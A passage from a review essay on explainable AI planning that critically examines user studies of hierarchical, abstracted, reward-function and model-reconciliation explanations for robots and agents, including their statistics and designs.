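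The researchers grouped the possible changes into five broader categories. For example, a power cut has switched on a PIN lock in one room and disabled the lift. The robot can mention the power cut first, then the lock and the lift only if the person needs those details. It learned how to choose between the two levels from examples of people's behavior.

The researchers compared this hierarchical method with two earlier ones that explain individual changes. Progressive explanation puts the changes in an order that people find easy to follow, while online explanation spreads them out as the robot carries out its plan. The researchers recruited 68 Mechanical Turk workers to play the trapped person and used 54 responses across 10 scenarios. After each explanation, participants chose the next action in the plan, wrote down what the robot intended, and judged whether it was acting as they expected.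 The researchers had made 3 of the 36 actions random so that participants would have some unexpected behavior to identify.

| | Hierarchical | Online | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations per scenario | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| Actions that people questioned | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |

People given hierarchical explanations reported the least mental demand and time pressure on the NASA-TLX, and rated their own performance highest. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama report that workload differed significantly between the three methods.

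The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. The program's output matched 51 of the 54 responses (94.4%), and the researchers used this figure to test whether the program had learned how much detail people prefer. A program could score well by explaining at the level people wanted, even if they still misunderstood the robot. The other two percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 54, and the paper does not state how many people saw each method.

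The number of actions people questioned is better evidence of understanding. Only three actions were random, so people given progressive explanations must have questioned at least four sensible actions on average. People given hierarchical explanations questioned close to three actions on average. However, someone who missed all three random actions and questioned three sensible ones would have the same total as someone who made no mistakes.

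Everyone had to identify the robot's next action, so the hierarchical group, unlike Verma and colleagues' capability group, did not get shorter answers. But they received fewer than half as many explanations. A question followed each explanation, so they probably also answered fewer than half as many questions, which could reduce workload by itself.

The two older methods show that results can change a lot without higher-level terms. They gave almost the same number of explanations, but their accuracy differed by 9 points, presumably because of order and timing. The hierarchical method's 8-point lead over online explanation could come from any mix of broader terms, fewer messages and better timing.

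### Guessing a robot's hidden choice

In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) gave all study participants the same possible answers. Their robot takes part in a group conversation and chooses among ten actions, each combining whom to address (one person or everyone) with a kind of remark (a question, statement, acknowledgement, follow-up or answer). A "flat" neural network chooses one of the ten directly, while a hierarchical network decides in stages, for example whom to address, then whether to start a topic or respond, then what kind of remark to make.

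The researchers explained each choice with decision trees and a language model, much as Zhang, Guo and colleagues did for the search-and-rescue agent. The flat network needed one tree. The hierarchical network had a tree for each decision, so the language model received a decision path for each stage.

Twenty people watched clips of the robot talking with two others. Four clips stopped just before the robot spoke, and participants read an explanation of what it was about to do, with the choice itself hidden. They then guessed whom the robot would address and what kind of remark it would make. Each person saw two hierarchical and two flat explanations. They also guessed the robot's choice in four other clips without any explanation.

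Accuracy did not differ significantly between hierarchical explanations, flat explanations and no explanation. But when people compared full explanations of the same clip, they preferred the hierarchical one 45 times out of 80 and the flat one 23 times (p = 0.014). The other 12 times, they accepted both or neither. Average satisfaction ratings for the two types of explanation (3.59 and 3.34) did not differ significantly, and neither did answers to the researchers' own questionnaire, although according to the paper's abstract, people rated hierarchical explanations as more helpful.

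The lack of a difference in accuracy is weak evidence that hierarchical explanations don't help. With 20 people and two clips each, there were only 40 guesses for each kind of explanation. If the guesses were independent and about half were right, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 22 percentage points. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was also hard because several remarks would have been reasonable at the same moment. Their offline results support this, since their best network's top prediction matched the robot's actual choice only 64% of the time in recorded shopping-mall conversations like those in the clips.

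A bigger problem with treating this as a test of higher-level terms is that both kinds of explanation used much the same terms. The researchers told the language model to keep both to the same length, 150 words by default, and to use only the two most relevant features in each. They also told it to replace the network's own labels, such as "initiative" and "responsive", with everyday phrases. In the two published examples, one from each network, the robot continues the current topic with a follow-up question and doesn't start something new. Readers of the flat explanation therefore also learned about a step that only the hierarchical network took explicitly.

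The explanations also came from two different networks, so they could contain different reasons for the same remark. People may have preferred the hierarchical explanations because the reasons in them seemed more sensible, and not because the network made its decision in stages.

### Separating understanding from shorter questions

Verma and colleagues changed the vocabulary a lot but also changed the answer options, while Nigro and colleagues kept the options the same but barely changed the vocabulary. A better test would make a large change to the vocabulary and give both groups the same answer options, preferably in a form that neither description uses. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a suitable kind of question, in which people see a map and say which way the agent will go, whether or not they have read an explanation about dangerous obstacles. In the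 Zelda game, both groups could look at a picture and point to the cell where they expect Link to be five keystrokes later. If the capability group still did better, the descriptions would have taught them something about the agent. If the two groups did equally well, the shorter options would be the likely reason for the original result.

Dividing the keystroke strings into arbitrary named blocks would also test the effect of length. "Block 1, block 4, block 2" is as short as a sequence of three capabilities, but the blocks don't correspond to anything a player would want to do. If people did just as well with blocks, the benefit would come from having fewer items to read, but if they did better with capabilities, the meaning of the terms would matter too.

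The agent should also have a habit that people cannot guess from the rules. For example, it might never pick up the key while Ganon is alive, although the rules allow it. The learned description of picking up the key should include Ganon's death as a precondition. The researchers could show participants Link beside the key with Ganon still alive and ask what the agent will do next. People who read only the rules would probably expect it to take the key, while those who understood the description would expect it to go after Ganon.

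In a more recent tutorial, *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (2025), Srivastava and Verma include how best to represent an agent's behavior for its users' needs among their questions for future research.

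## Removing, grouping and compressing detail by rule

In the Zelda and earthquake experiments, people supplied the higher-level terms, either as a list of facts or as a set of categories. The researchers had no measure of how much less detail one version contained than another, so they could compare kinds of explanation but not amounts of detail. Other researchers have set the amount of detail with a formal rule. This makes it possible to test how an explanation's effect changes with the amount of detail, much as a dose-response test in medicine measures how a drug's effect changes with the dose.

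### Explaining what an agent values

Some of this work explains an agent's reward function instead of a particular plan. A reward function gives every situation a number, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can. A common form is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ is a feature of situation s, and each w is its weight. For the hospital robot, the features might be the number of orders it has delivered and the number of floors it has travelled, with weights of 10 and −1. After two orders and ten floors, the reward would be 20 − 10 = 10.

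In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) planned to compare six ways to explain a reward function. Three describe the function's features, giving the complete list with weights, a subset of the list, or an abstraction that merges several features into one. The other three show behavior, through the agent's best and worst routes, its actions in situations where a mistake would have serious consequences, or reward bars like those in the tank game. Sanneman and Shah expected describing features to work better in simple settings and showing behavior to work better in complex ones.

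The results did not fit that expectation well. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, report that showing people the reward function directly was effective regardless of how many features it had, but that complete or nearly complete information came with higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than anything except direct information, and when there were many features they also came with lower workload and better ratings. A designer who cares only about understanding would therefore show the whole function, but one with busy users might prefer an abstraction.

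Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, found a similar trade-off across a series of experiments and added that the abstraction has to suit the setting and the user. The thesis also found two separate components in how closely a person's idea of the reward matches the agent's: knowing the features and their weights, and knowing what behavior follows from them. This distinction resembles the gap in the tank game between describing the agent and predicting its next move.

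### The information bottleneck

Anyone who merges features by hand has to guess which ones belong together and when to stop. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, automated this with the information bottleneck, a method from information theory. A program looks for the grouping that maximizes

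I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z).

X is the exact situation, such as the agent's square on a map, and Y is the reward there. Z is the group that contains the situation, and the explanation shows people only the groups. The informativeness, I(Y;Z), is how many bits of information the group gives about the reward. The complexity, I(X;Z), is how many bits it gives about the exact situation. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. β is the penalty for each bit of complexity, so a higher β leads to fewer, broader groups.

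Suppose four equally likely situations have rewards of 10, 10, 0 and 0. Listing them separately takes 2 bits, but only 1 bit is about the reward. With β at 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Merging the two situations worth 10 into one group and the two worth 0 into another halves the complexity and keeps the bit about the reward, so the score rises to 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

If the rewards are instead 10, 9, 1 and 0, any merging loses some information about the reward. The researchers measured this loss as distortion, the mean squared error of the best guess at the reward given only the group. The best guess is the group's average. For a group containing 10 and 9 it is 9.5, which is off by 0.5 in both cases, giving a mean squared error of 0.25. If all four situations form a single group, the best guess is 5, and the squared errors of 25, 16, 16 and 25 average 20.5.

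| Groups | Complexity in bits | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 20.5 |
| 10 with 9, and 1 with 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 with 0, and 9 with 1 | 1 | 20.5 |
| Each on its own | 2 | 0 |

The first bit removes almost all of the error if the groups are good and none if they are bad. The formula scores both pairings the same, because each rules out two of the four possible rewards and so carries 1 bit about the reward. It doesn't account for how far apart the remaining rewards are. Sanneman and colleagues preferred distortion because measures of informativeness don't reflect that some errors are worse than others.

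### Heat maps with one to eight regions

The researchers ran two online surveys. In the first, the agent crossed a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and +1. Each participant worked with two grids. In the "Manhattan" grid, one square was worth +1 and the value fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, so neighboring squares had similar values. In the other grid, the values were random. The explanation was a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions and showed one value for each.

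To vary complexity and distortion separately, the researchers also made deliberately poor maps that grouped squares by row or column regardless of their rewards. If every map had been as accurate as its number of bits allowed, complexity and distortion would have changed together. A map of vertical strips can contain as many bits as a map based on the rewards but represent those rewards much less accurately. Each grid had 15 maps, with three kinds of map at five levels of complexity.

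The second survey used 122 colors instead of squares. In one version, a color's reward was the amount of blue in it. In the other, the researchers divided the range of blue into eight bands and gave them scrambled rewards, so two nearly identical blues could be worth 0.5 and −0.5. Some of the poor maps grouped colors by the amount of red.

Participants answered two kinds of question about each map. In the ranking question, they ordered squares or colors by importance. A square worth −1 is as important as one worth +1. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons that the person's ranking shares with the true one, divided by the number of distinct comparisons that appear in either. If the true order is A, B, C and the person answers A, C, B, both rankings place A above B and A above C, but one places B above C and the other places C above B. The rankings share two of the four distinct comparisons,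 so the score is 0.5.

In the route question, participants marked the path from start to goal that would collect the most reward. Its score is

1 − (R_best − R_person) / (R_best − R_worst).

If the best route earns 5 points, the worst earns −3 and the person's route earns 3, the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. This question is close to forward prediction, because an agent with that reward function would take the best route.

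Participants also filled in the six NASA-TLX ratings after each map. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Fifty-one people completed the grid survey and 47 completed the color survey. The researchers excluded those who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers, leaving 45 in each survey.

### Workload rose with complexity

The researchers used Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another.

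| | Ranking score and distortion | Route score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Colors, smooth reward | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colors, scrambled reward | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

Where the table gives a correlation without a p-value, Sanneman and colleagues report p < 0.001. Workload rose with complexity in all four cases, but only the random grid's correlation was significant on its own. The p-values for workload in the color survey look low, because with 45 people, correlations of 0.24 and 0.18 would normally give p-values of about 0.11 and 0.24. Better evidence comes from an analysis that combines both maps each person saw and allows for some people rating everything as harder than others do. In that analysis, workload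 rose significantly with complexity in both surveys.

The line fitted to the grid survey predicts a workload of 80 points for a map with no information and about 34 more points per bit, so about 147 for a map with 2 bits. The line for the color survey starts at 156 and rises by about 39 points per bit. If the two surveys scored the questionnaire in the same way, a color map with no information was more work than a grid map with 2 bits, so the setting and the display mattered at least as much as the amount of detail.

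The display may also explain why distortion did not predict route scores for colors. In the grid survey, the heat map had the same layout as the grid where people marked their route. In the color survey, people had to find each color on a chart, look up its value, and copy it to a separate grid before planning a route. The researchers also note that some people found the best route by luck even when their map contained no useful information. The correlation between distortion and route score was still not significant when the analysis combined both color tasks (p = 0.12).

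### How much the maps taught people

The strong correlations with distortion are less impressive because the heat map was on the screen while people answered. Someone who copied its values correctly would score well if the map was accurate and badly if it wasn't, so the score would depend almost entirely on the map. The correlation of −0.97 among 45 people suggests that individual differences had very little effect on the scores, which is what careful copying would produce. The ranking result therefore shows that people could read the maps, but not that they built a mental model they could use later without one. In the StarCraft and Zelda experiments, by contrast, people had to apply what they had read to new scenes.

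The route question required more work because people had to combine the values of nine squares. The fitted line for the grid survey predicts a score of about 0.58 when distortion is 0.2 and about 0.80 when it is 0.1. But this line also describes how much a better map helps someone who can see it.

The workload results are more useful to a designer because they don't follow from how the researchers made the maps. Together with the poor maps, they suggest that bits used on the wrong distinctions still add to the reader's effort. Someone reading a map of vertical strips must keep track of several regions but learns little about the rewards.

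Counting bits also leaves out some of what makes a map hard to read. Squares with similar rewards form neat regions in the Manhattan grid but can be anywhere in the random grid, so a random-grid map with the same number of bits may look like a patchwork. This could be why workload rose more consistently with complexity in the random grid, though the researchers did not test it.

Both surveys also covered a narrow range of detail. The maximum was eight regions, compared with 24 bars in the tank game, so the surveys could easily have missed a point at which more detail starts to lower understanding. In the 2024 conference version of the study, Sanneman and colleagues suggest that workload could also rise again when an explanation becomes too simple to interpret easily. They planned for only about three responses to each map, or nine at each level of complexity for each grid, which is enough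 to detect a general upward trend but not a change in that trend.

The program also needs the true reward function before it can group anything. This requirement is reasonable for an agent whose designers wrote the function, but harder to meet for one that learned its goals from people's behavior. Finally, the exact version of the method becomes slow on larger problems.

### Removing and clustering details

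The bottleneck allows some error in exchange for simplicity. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) uses a stricter rule that lets a program drop or merge details only if its answers stay the same in a given set of cases. The programs use answer set programming, which expresses a problem as logical rules from which a solver finds the solutions, called answer sets.

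They illustrate the rule with an example about flowers. A flower needs water if it lives in water or mud. It has a scent if it needs water, has spiky leaves and has a head larger than its leaves. The program has to deal with three flowers:

| Leaves | Habitat | Head larger than leaves? | Scent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiky | Water | Yes | Yes |
| Spiky | Mud | No | No |
| Spiky | Sand | Yes | No |

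Removal deletes details that make no difference. All three flowers have spiky leaves, so the condition about leaves doesn't help distinguish them and can be deleted. Clustering merges details that lead to the same conclusion. A flower in either water or mud needs water, so the two habitats become one, "water or mud", while sand stays separate.

The full explanation for the first flower is that it has a scent, because its leaves are spiky; its head is larger than its leaves; and it needs water, because it lives in water. After both operations, the explanation is that the flower's head is larger than its leaves and it needs water, because it lives in water or mud.

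In symbols, a simplification m is acceptable if, for every case F in the set,

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F)).

P is the program's rules, and AS gives the answer sets. Simplifying the solution to the full problem must give the same result as solving the simplified problem. Clustering therefore resembles merging the two situations worth 10 in the bottleneck example, which lost no information about the reward.

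The guarantee covers only the cases in the set. If a fourth flower has smooth leaves, lives in water and has a large head, the full rule correctly predicts no scent, but the simplified rule predicts a scent. For a planner, this means a detail that never mattered in the jobs used to build the explanation can still matter in the next job.

Clustering makes the description of a particular flower vaguer, but it can give the reader more information about the next one, so "less detail" describes it badly. "Water or mud" is longer than "water", and the reader learns from it that mud would have worked as well. Someone who reads only that a flower needs water because it lives in water may not know what a flower in mud needs.

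### Four groups and three kinds of plant

Saribatur and colleagues tested the two operations online with flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Each plant or mushroom had six attributes, and the program answered one neutral question about it, such as whether a cactus grows slowly. Participants saw two positive examples of each kind, with a table of attributes and an explanation. They then judged six new examples without explanations and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One group read the full explanations, and the others read explanations with removal, clustering or both.

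All four groups answered the same questions, so no group could have benefited from shorter answer options, as may have happened in the Zelda experiment. The explanations were no longer visible when they answered, so a difference in answer time could not come from having less to read.

Accuracy differed between the groups (F = 2.72, p = 0.049). Both groups with clustering were more accurate than the group with full explanations (p = 0.009 for clustering alone and p = 0.016 for clustering with removal). Removal alone did not significantly affect accuracy. Answer time also differed (F = 6.41, p = 0.001). The group with both operations answered faster than the groups with full explanations (p = 0.018) and clustering alone (p = 0.017).

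The explanations had no significant effect on confidence (p = 0.19), so the groups that did better were not significantly more confident. Participants also rated all four kinds of explanation about equally useful.

The researchers conclude that clustering improves understanding and that removal reduces effort, but the data only partly support the claim about removal. Adding removal to clustering made people faster, but the group with removal alone was not significantly faster than the group with full explanations. The removal-only group had just 15 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a real gain. Answer time is also an indirect measure of effort, and the researchers did not use a workload questionnaire.

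The accuracy result is fragile too. Comparing four groups in pairs takes six tests, which raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The p-values for accuracy appear to be uncorrected for this. The Bonferroni correction, a common method that multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, would raise them to about 0.054 and 0.096. The tests of answer time used a method that already allows for multiple comparisons.

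The reported sample sizes are also inconsistent. Of the 103 people who finished, the researchers excluded five, which leaves 98. They give the final sample as 99, but the four groups add up to 97, and so do the counts by gender. The discrepancy matters because the overall p-value for accuracy is 0.049, so two people could decide whether the result counts as significant.

The groups also differed greatly in size, with 19 people receiving full explanations, 19 clustering, 15 removal and 44 both. The researchers attribute this to real-time random assignment. If everyone had an equal chance of joining each group and stayed to the end, one group would reach 44 of the 97 people less than once in 10,000 tries. Uneven dropout could have contributed, because 157 people started the survey. If more people quit in some groups than in others, those who stayed might not be comparable. The groups did not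 differ significantly in age, gender or self-reported knowledge, but they could still have differed in patience or reasoning ability.

The test could not have shown any harm from removing details either. The researchers chose which details to remove by looking at all the examples and test questions, so a removed detail never affected the right answer. Someone checking a real system can't be sure that the removed details won't matter in future cases.

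### Length and new concepts

Earlier research varied explanations in small steps without a rule to decide what was irrelevant. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied the number of lines, the number of terms in a line, the number of new concepts and how often variables recurred. People generally took longer with more complex explanations, by about 20 seconds for new concepts and about 10 seconds for greater length. New concepts slowed people significantly in both subject areas tested, while extra lines did so only in the one about recipes.

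The first version of that work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), ranks the effects differently, with extra lines causing the biggest delays. It also reports that satisfaction fell as complexity rose but accuracy changed little. People seem to have dealt with harder explanations by taking more time, at least when they had no time limit. Someone under time pressure, such as a nurse with a robot waiting, might make more mistakes instead.

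The effect of new concepts matters for grouping because a group often has a new name. In the 2018 experiments, people answered about 12 to 15 seconds faster when the explanation worked a concept into its lines than when it defined the concept separately. The clusters in the plant experiment were plain lists such as "water or mud", so readers had no new word to learn. A clustering method that called the same group "hydric habitats" might lose some of the benefit.

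### Applying the rules to plans

Saribatur and colleagues introduce answer set programming with a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, but their participants only classified plants. Classifying plants leaves out an important feature of plans, that the effects of one action are often the preconditions of another. A fact that looks irrelevant to most steps may therefore be the only reason for one of them.

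Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) also define removal for planning models in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*. They remove one fact at a time, which produces a network of increasingly simple models. Every valid plan in the full model has a counterpart in the simpler ones, but a simpler model may also allow plans that fail in the full model. Suppose someone removes the fact "the lift is working" from the hospital robot's full model. The robot's usual plan still looks valid, but so does a plan that relies on a broken lift. If a nurse then asks why the robot is waiting on the ground floor, the explanation has to restore that fact.

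The plant rule kept every yes and no answer the same for the chosen cases, but this rule for removing detail from a planning model only keeps good plans valid and can make bad plans look valid too. That is acceptable for someone who wants to follow a plan they already trust, but risky for someone whose job is to find its faults.

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) tested the effect of selecting detail when explaining a robot's route across a grid. The basic explanations stated moves, such as going east at a certain square. Selective explanations focused on critical squares, and people understood them faster. Adding a reason for a move, such as that it leads to the shortest route, improved understanding. The researchers expected that combining selection with both kinds of reason in the experiment would improve understanding further, but it did not.

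## Partial and complete explanations of plans and policies

A person can judge a plan correctly without knowing everything the planner knows, as long as the explanation includes the facts that affect that judgment. The facts it must include depend on what the person already believes, so several research groups have tried to identify the missing facts automatically and test how people respond to them.

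### Correcting a person's picture of the task

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) introduced model reconciliation, a method for choosing which differences to explain between the user's model of the task and the planner's. In an invented example, a robot has to reach a room in a damaged building, and its commander is outside with an old map. Three corridors lead to the room.

| Place | Length | Commander's map | Robot's map |
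|---|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 10 m | Clear | Blocked |
| Middle corridor | 20 m | Blocked | Clear |
| South corridor | 30 m | Clear | Blocked |
| Storeroom door | – | Clear | Blocked |

The robot plans to take the middle corridor. On the commander's map this is impossible, and the north corridor looks best.

A model patch explanation gives every difference between the two pictures, here four facts. A plan patch explanation gives only the differences that concern actions in the plan, so the commander learns that the middle corridor is clear. The plan now looks workable, but the north corridor still looks shorter. A minimally complete explanation gives the smallest set of differences that makes the plan look optimal, so the commander learns that the middle corridor is clear and the north corridor is blocked. The commander doesn't need to hear about the south corridor, which would be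 a longer route even if it were clear.

In symbols, an explanation of plan π is complete if

C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂),

where M̂ is the person's picture of the task after the explanation, C(π, M̂) is the cost of the plan in that picture, and C*(M̂) is the cost of the cheapest plan in it. After the plan patch explanation, the two costs are 20 and 10. After the minimally complete explanation, both are 20.

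A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the user learns more about the planner's model. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. A user who expects the robot to drive straight off needs only one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the user later learns that moving also requires crouching, they will expect a separate crouching action, and the plan will look wrong again. A minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that stays complete whatever else the user learns about the model. In this example, it consists of the facts that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch and that moving requires crouching.

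The basic method needs both a model of what the person believes and a person who can work out the best plan from the right facts. This is easy with three corridors, but with hundreds of possible plans, someone could receive a complete explanation and still not see that the plan is optimal.

### What people include when they explain a plan

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2019) tested these types of explanation in two studies. In the first, 22 people played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map and a teammate's outdated one, and marked changes on the teammate's map to show that the plan was correct and optimal. The researchers asked ten of the participants to use as little information as possible.

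People who weren't asked to leave out irrelevant details mostly marked every difference, while most of those who were asked gave minimally complete explanations. Few people in either group gave plan patch explanations. The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being asked, and suggest that they didn't because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

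Because the instructions told people to mark changes on a map, the study can't show that they would naturally explain plans this way. Many also added written comments, and more people agreed that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some comments compared the plan's cost with that of a particular alternative. The researchers noticed that an explanation can be shorter once the plan has been carried out. A commander who has watched the robot drive down the middle corridor already knows it is clear, and needs to hear only that the north corridor is blocked.

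Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) gave people more freedom in their study, *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*. They showed 20 people four planning problems and an optimal plan for each. They then added a restriction that made the plan worse or the problem impossible, and asked people to explain why. Each person answered two such questions per problem, which gave 160 explanations.

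In one problem, a driver has to deliver meat to a butcher and cereal to a grocer. The depot is 10 minutes from the grocer and 20 minutes from the butcher, and the two shops are 15 minutes apart. Unrefrigerated meat spoils after 21 minutes. A refrigerated truck can visit the grocer first and drive for 25 minutes, but an unrefrigerated truck has to visit the butcher first, which takes 35 minutes of driving.

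To check a reason, the researchers removed the corresponding detail from the problem, a method from *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2024). They then calculated two scores:

Convergence = 1 − (gap between the two plans after removal) / (gap before)

Perturbation = (change in the cost of the original plan) / (its original cost)

If meat never spoiled, both trucks could drive for 25 minutes. Counting only driving time, convergence is 1 − 0/10 = 1 and perturbation is 0/25 = 0, so the spoilage rule explains the whole difference without changing the original plan's driving time. If someone instead ignored the drive between the two shops, both trucks could finish in 10 minutes. Convergence would still be 1, but perturbation would be 15/25 = 0.6, so this removes the gap by making the problem very different.

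The researchers could match 151 of the 160 explanations (94%) to at least one removable detail. They classed 123 explanations as causal, while the other 37 only described how the plans differed. Altogether they found 265 reasons:

| Effect of removing the detail | Reasons |
|---|---|
| Closes the gap, original cost unchanged | 127 |
| Closes the gap, original cost changes | 32 |
| Closes part of the gap | 58 |
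| Makes no difference | 48 |

For example, in 16 answers, people said that an unrefrigerated truck could not make the delivery because it was too heavy for the bridge between the depot and the butcher. This is true but partial, because even without the weight limit the truck would be slower than the refrigerated one. In a satellite problem, several people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing something else.

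These counts don't show how many answers were complete, because the researchers scored each reason separately and two partial reasons could together explain the full gap. Their significance tests also treat the answers as independent, although each person wrote eight. The researchers expected people to give a single reason, but only 71 of the 151 explanations contained only one.

In *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), the same team used the results to guide a program that searches for explanations. The program looks for details whose removal completely closes the gap in plan quality, so it should not copy the irrelevant reasons that people gave. But participants only wrote explanations, and nobody tested whether reading them helps others judge a plan.

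### Judging plans from complete and partial explanations

The second study by Chakraborti and colleagues did test readers, with 27 people playing the commander in a game with 12 maps that might be out of date. They saw the robot's plan and had to say whether it was optimal or merely workable. They could also ask for an explanation or pass. A correct answer earned 50 points, a mistake lost 20 and asking for an explanation lost 5. Someone who asked for all 12 explanations and made no mistakes would score 540, exactly enough for the largest bonus. The researchers warned participants that accepting an impossible plan would lose 400 points, although no plan was impossible.

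When people asked about the robot's best plan, they randomly received a model patch, plan patch or minimally complete explanation. The plan patch explanation also compared the plan with one the commander might expect, which was enough to prove the plan optimal on most maps. On five maps, it proved only that the plan would work.

Most people who asked for an explanation answered correctly, whichever type they received. With the two complete types, they recognized the plan as optimal. On the five maps where the plan patch explanation was incomplete, they mostly answered that the plan was workable but not optimal. The researchers counted this as correct because the explanation did not support a stronger conclusion.

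In these cases, people understood the explanation but wrongly concluded that the plan was not the robot's best. In practice, a commander who knows only that the middle corridor is clear might order the robot into the north corridor, which is blocked.

The answers on those five maps are also the best evidence that people used the explanations. When people saw a complete explanation of the robot's best plan, "optimal" was always the right answer, so they could have answered correctly just by trusting the robot. The researchers report no statistical comparison of the three types, so the study can't show whether the extra facts in a model patch explanation helped or distracted people.

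People's requests for explanations did not always match the theory's predictions. They didn't ask for one in about 40% of cases where the robot's plan looked worse than another on their map, and they asked in about a third of cases where it already looked optimal. The researchers attribute this partly to people's limited ability to work out the best plan and partly to the game's penalties. An earlier version of the paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), reports that people seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other.

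A robot can also avoid explaining by choosing a plan that already looks optimal to the commander, but such plans have a high cost. In the 2018 version, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 facts to explain. Plans that needed no explanation cost 16, while compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one fact.

Most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. Each person could receive several types of explanation, so these ratings don't show whether complete explanations raised trust more than partial ones. The study also didn't test whether the explanations would lead people to trust a bad plan, because every plan worked.

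### Fitting the explanation to what a person knows

A planner rarely has an exact model of its user's beliefs. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, estimate those beliefs from the user's question, using a network of simplified models like the one in their 2018 paper. In their example, a Mars rover needs its battery above 75% to sample a rock, so it returns to base to recharge first. A newcomer might ask why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. An engineer might ask why it doesn't recharge from its solar panels on the way, which shows that the engineer already takes the battery into account.

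In this method, an explanation is complete if it rules out every alternative the user has raised. Ruling these out is easier than proving that no better plan exists. The same explanation can therefore be complete for one person's question and incomplete for another's.

The researchers tested abstraction on 28 students who played a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a marked place, in which they first had to turn on a switch. The students knew which actions were available but not what each one required or achieved. Whenever they tried an invalid action, they saw an explanation. Half the students saw the full state of the game and all the rules, while the other half saw only information related to one unmet requirement, plus any facts from their earlier mistakes.

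| Average | Full explanation | Abstract explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 201 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Weighted workload, out of 20 | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Part due to mental demand | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Part due to performance | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The students with abstract explanations were 19% faster and reported less workload, mostly because of lower mental demand. They scored higher on the performance item, which means they thought they did worse or gave the item more weight. Sreedharan and colleagues call the differences significant but report no statistical test or measure of spread, and with 14 people per group, a few slow players could account for much of the difference in time.

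The abstract explanations were also more focused, because they concerned a requirement the player had just failed to meet. A third group given equally short explanations of randomly chosen facts would have shown whether people benefited from having less to read or from seeing the right fact. The task also differed from judging a plan, since the students had to find a solution themselves.

Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023), in *PLEASE*, fit explanations to the words a person knows. Their program removes unfamiliar terms while preserving the conclusion, an operation called forgetting. Suppose an explanation has four statements:

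1. The robot is charged.
2. The lift works.
3. If the lift works, the robot has vertical access.
4. If the robot is charged and has vertical access, it can deliver the medicine.

Forgetting "vertical access" combines the last two statements into one: if the robot is charged and the lift works, it can deliver the medicine. The explanation now has three statements and still proves that the robot can deliver.

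In their experiment, 120 people read about a robot that moved across a grid and sent some data to its supervisor. The researchers replaced some terms in the robot's explanation with Greek letters and told people the meaning of one, two or three of them. In each of these three groups, half got an explanation that used only the terms they knew, and half got the standard one. Everyone then rated the explanation on seven questions, each scored out of 5.

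| Letters with known meanings | Average rating, personalized | Average rating, standard | Questions with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.9 | 2.5 | 7 of 7 |
| Two | 4.2 | 2.7 | 7 of 7 |
| Three | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3 of 7 |

Vasileiou and Yeoh suggest that personalization matters less as vocabulary grows. The gap in ratings between the personalized and standard explanations did shrink when the vocabulary grew from two letters to three, but mainly because people rated the personalized explanation lower. Ratings of the standard explanation hardly rose, though if the suggestion were right, one would expect it to become much easier to understand when people know more of its terms.

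The advantage in the first two groups is not surprising, because people generally prefer explanations without unexplained symbols. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could use the explanations to predict the robot's behavior or judge a plan. People who knew one letter rated the personalized explanation as more complete than the standard one (3.75 versus 2.60), although personalization works by removing terms. Completeness ratings seem to depend on whether readers can follow the explanation, so they are a poor measure of how much it covers.

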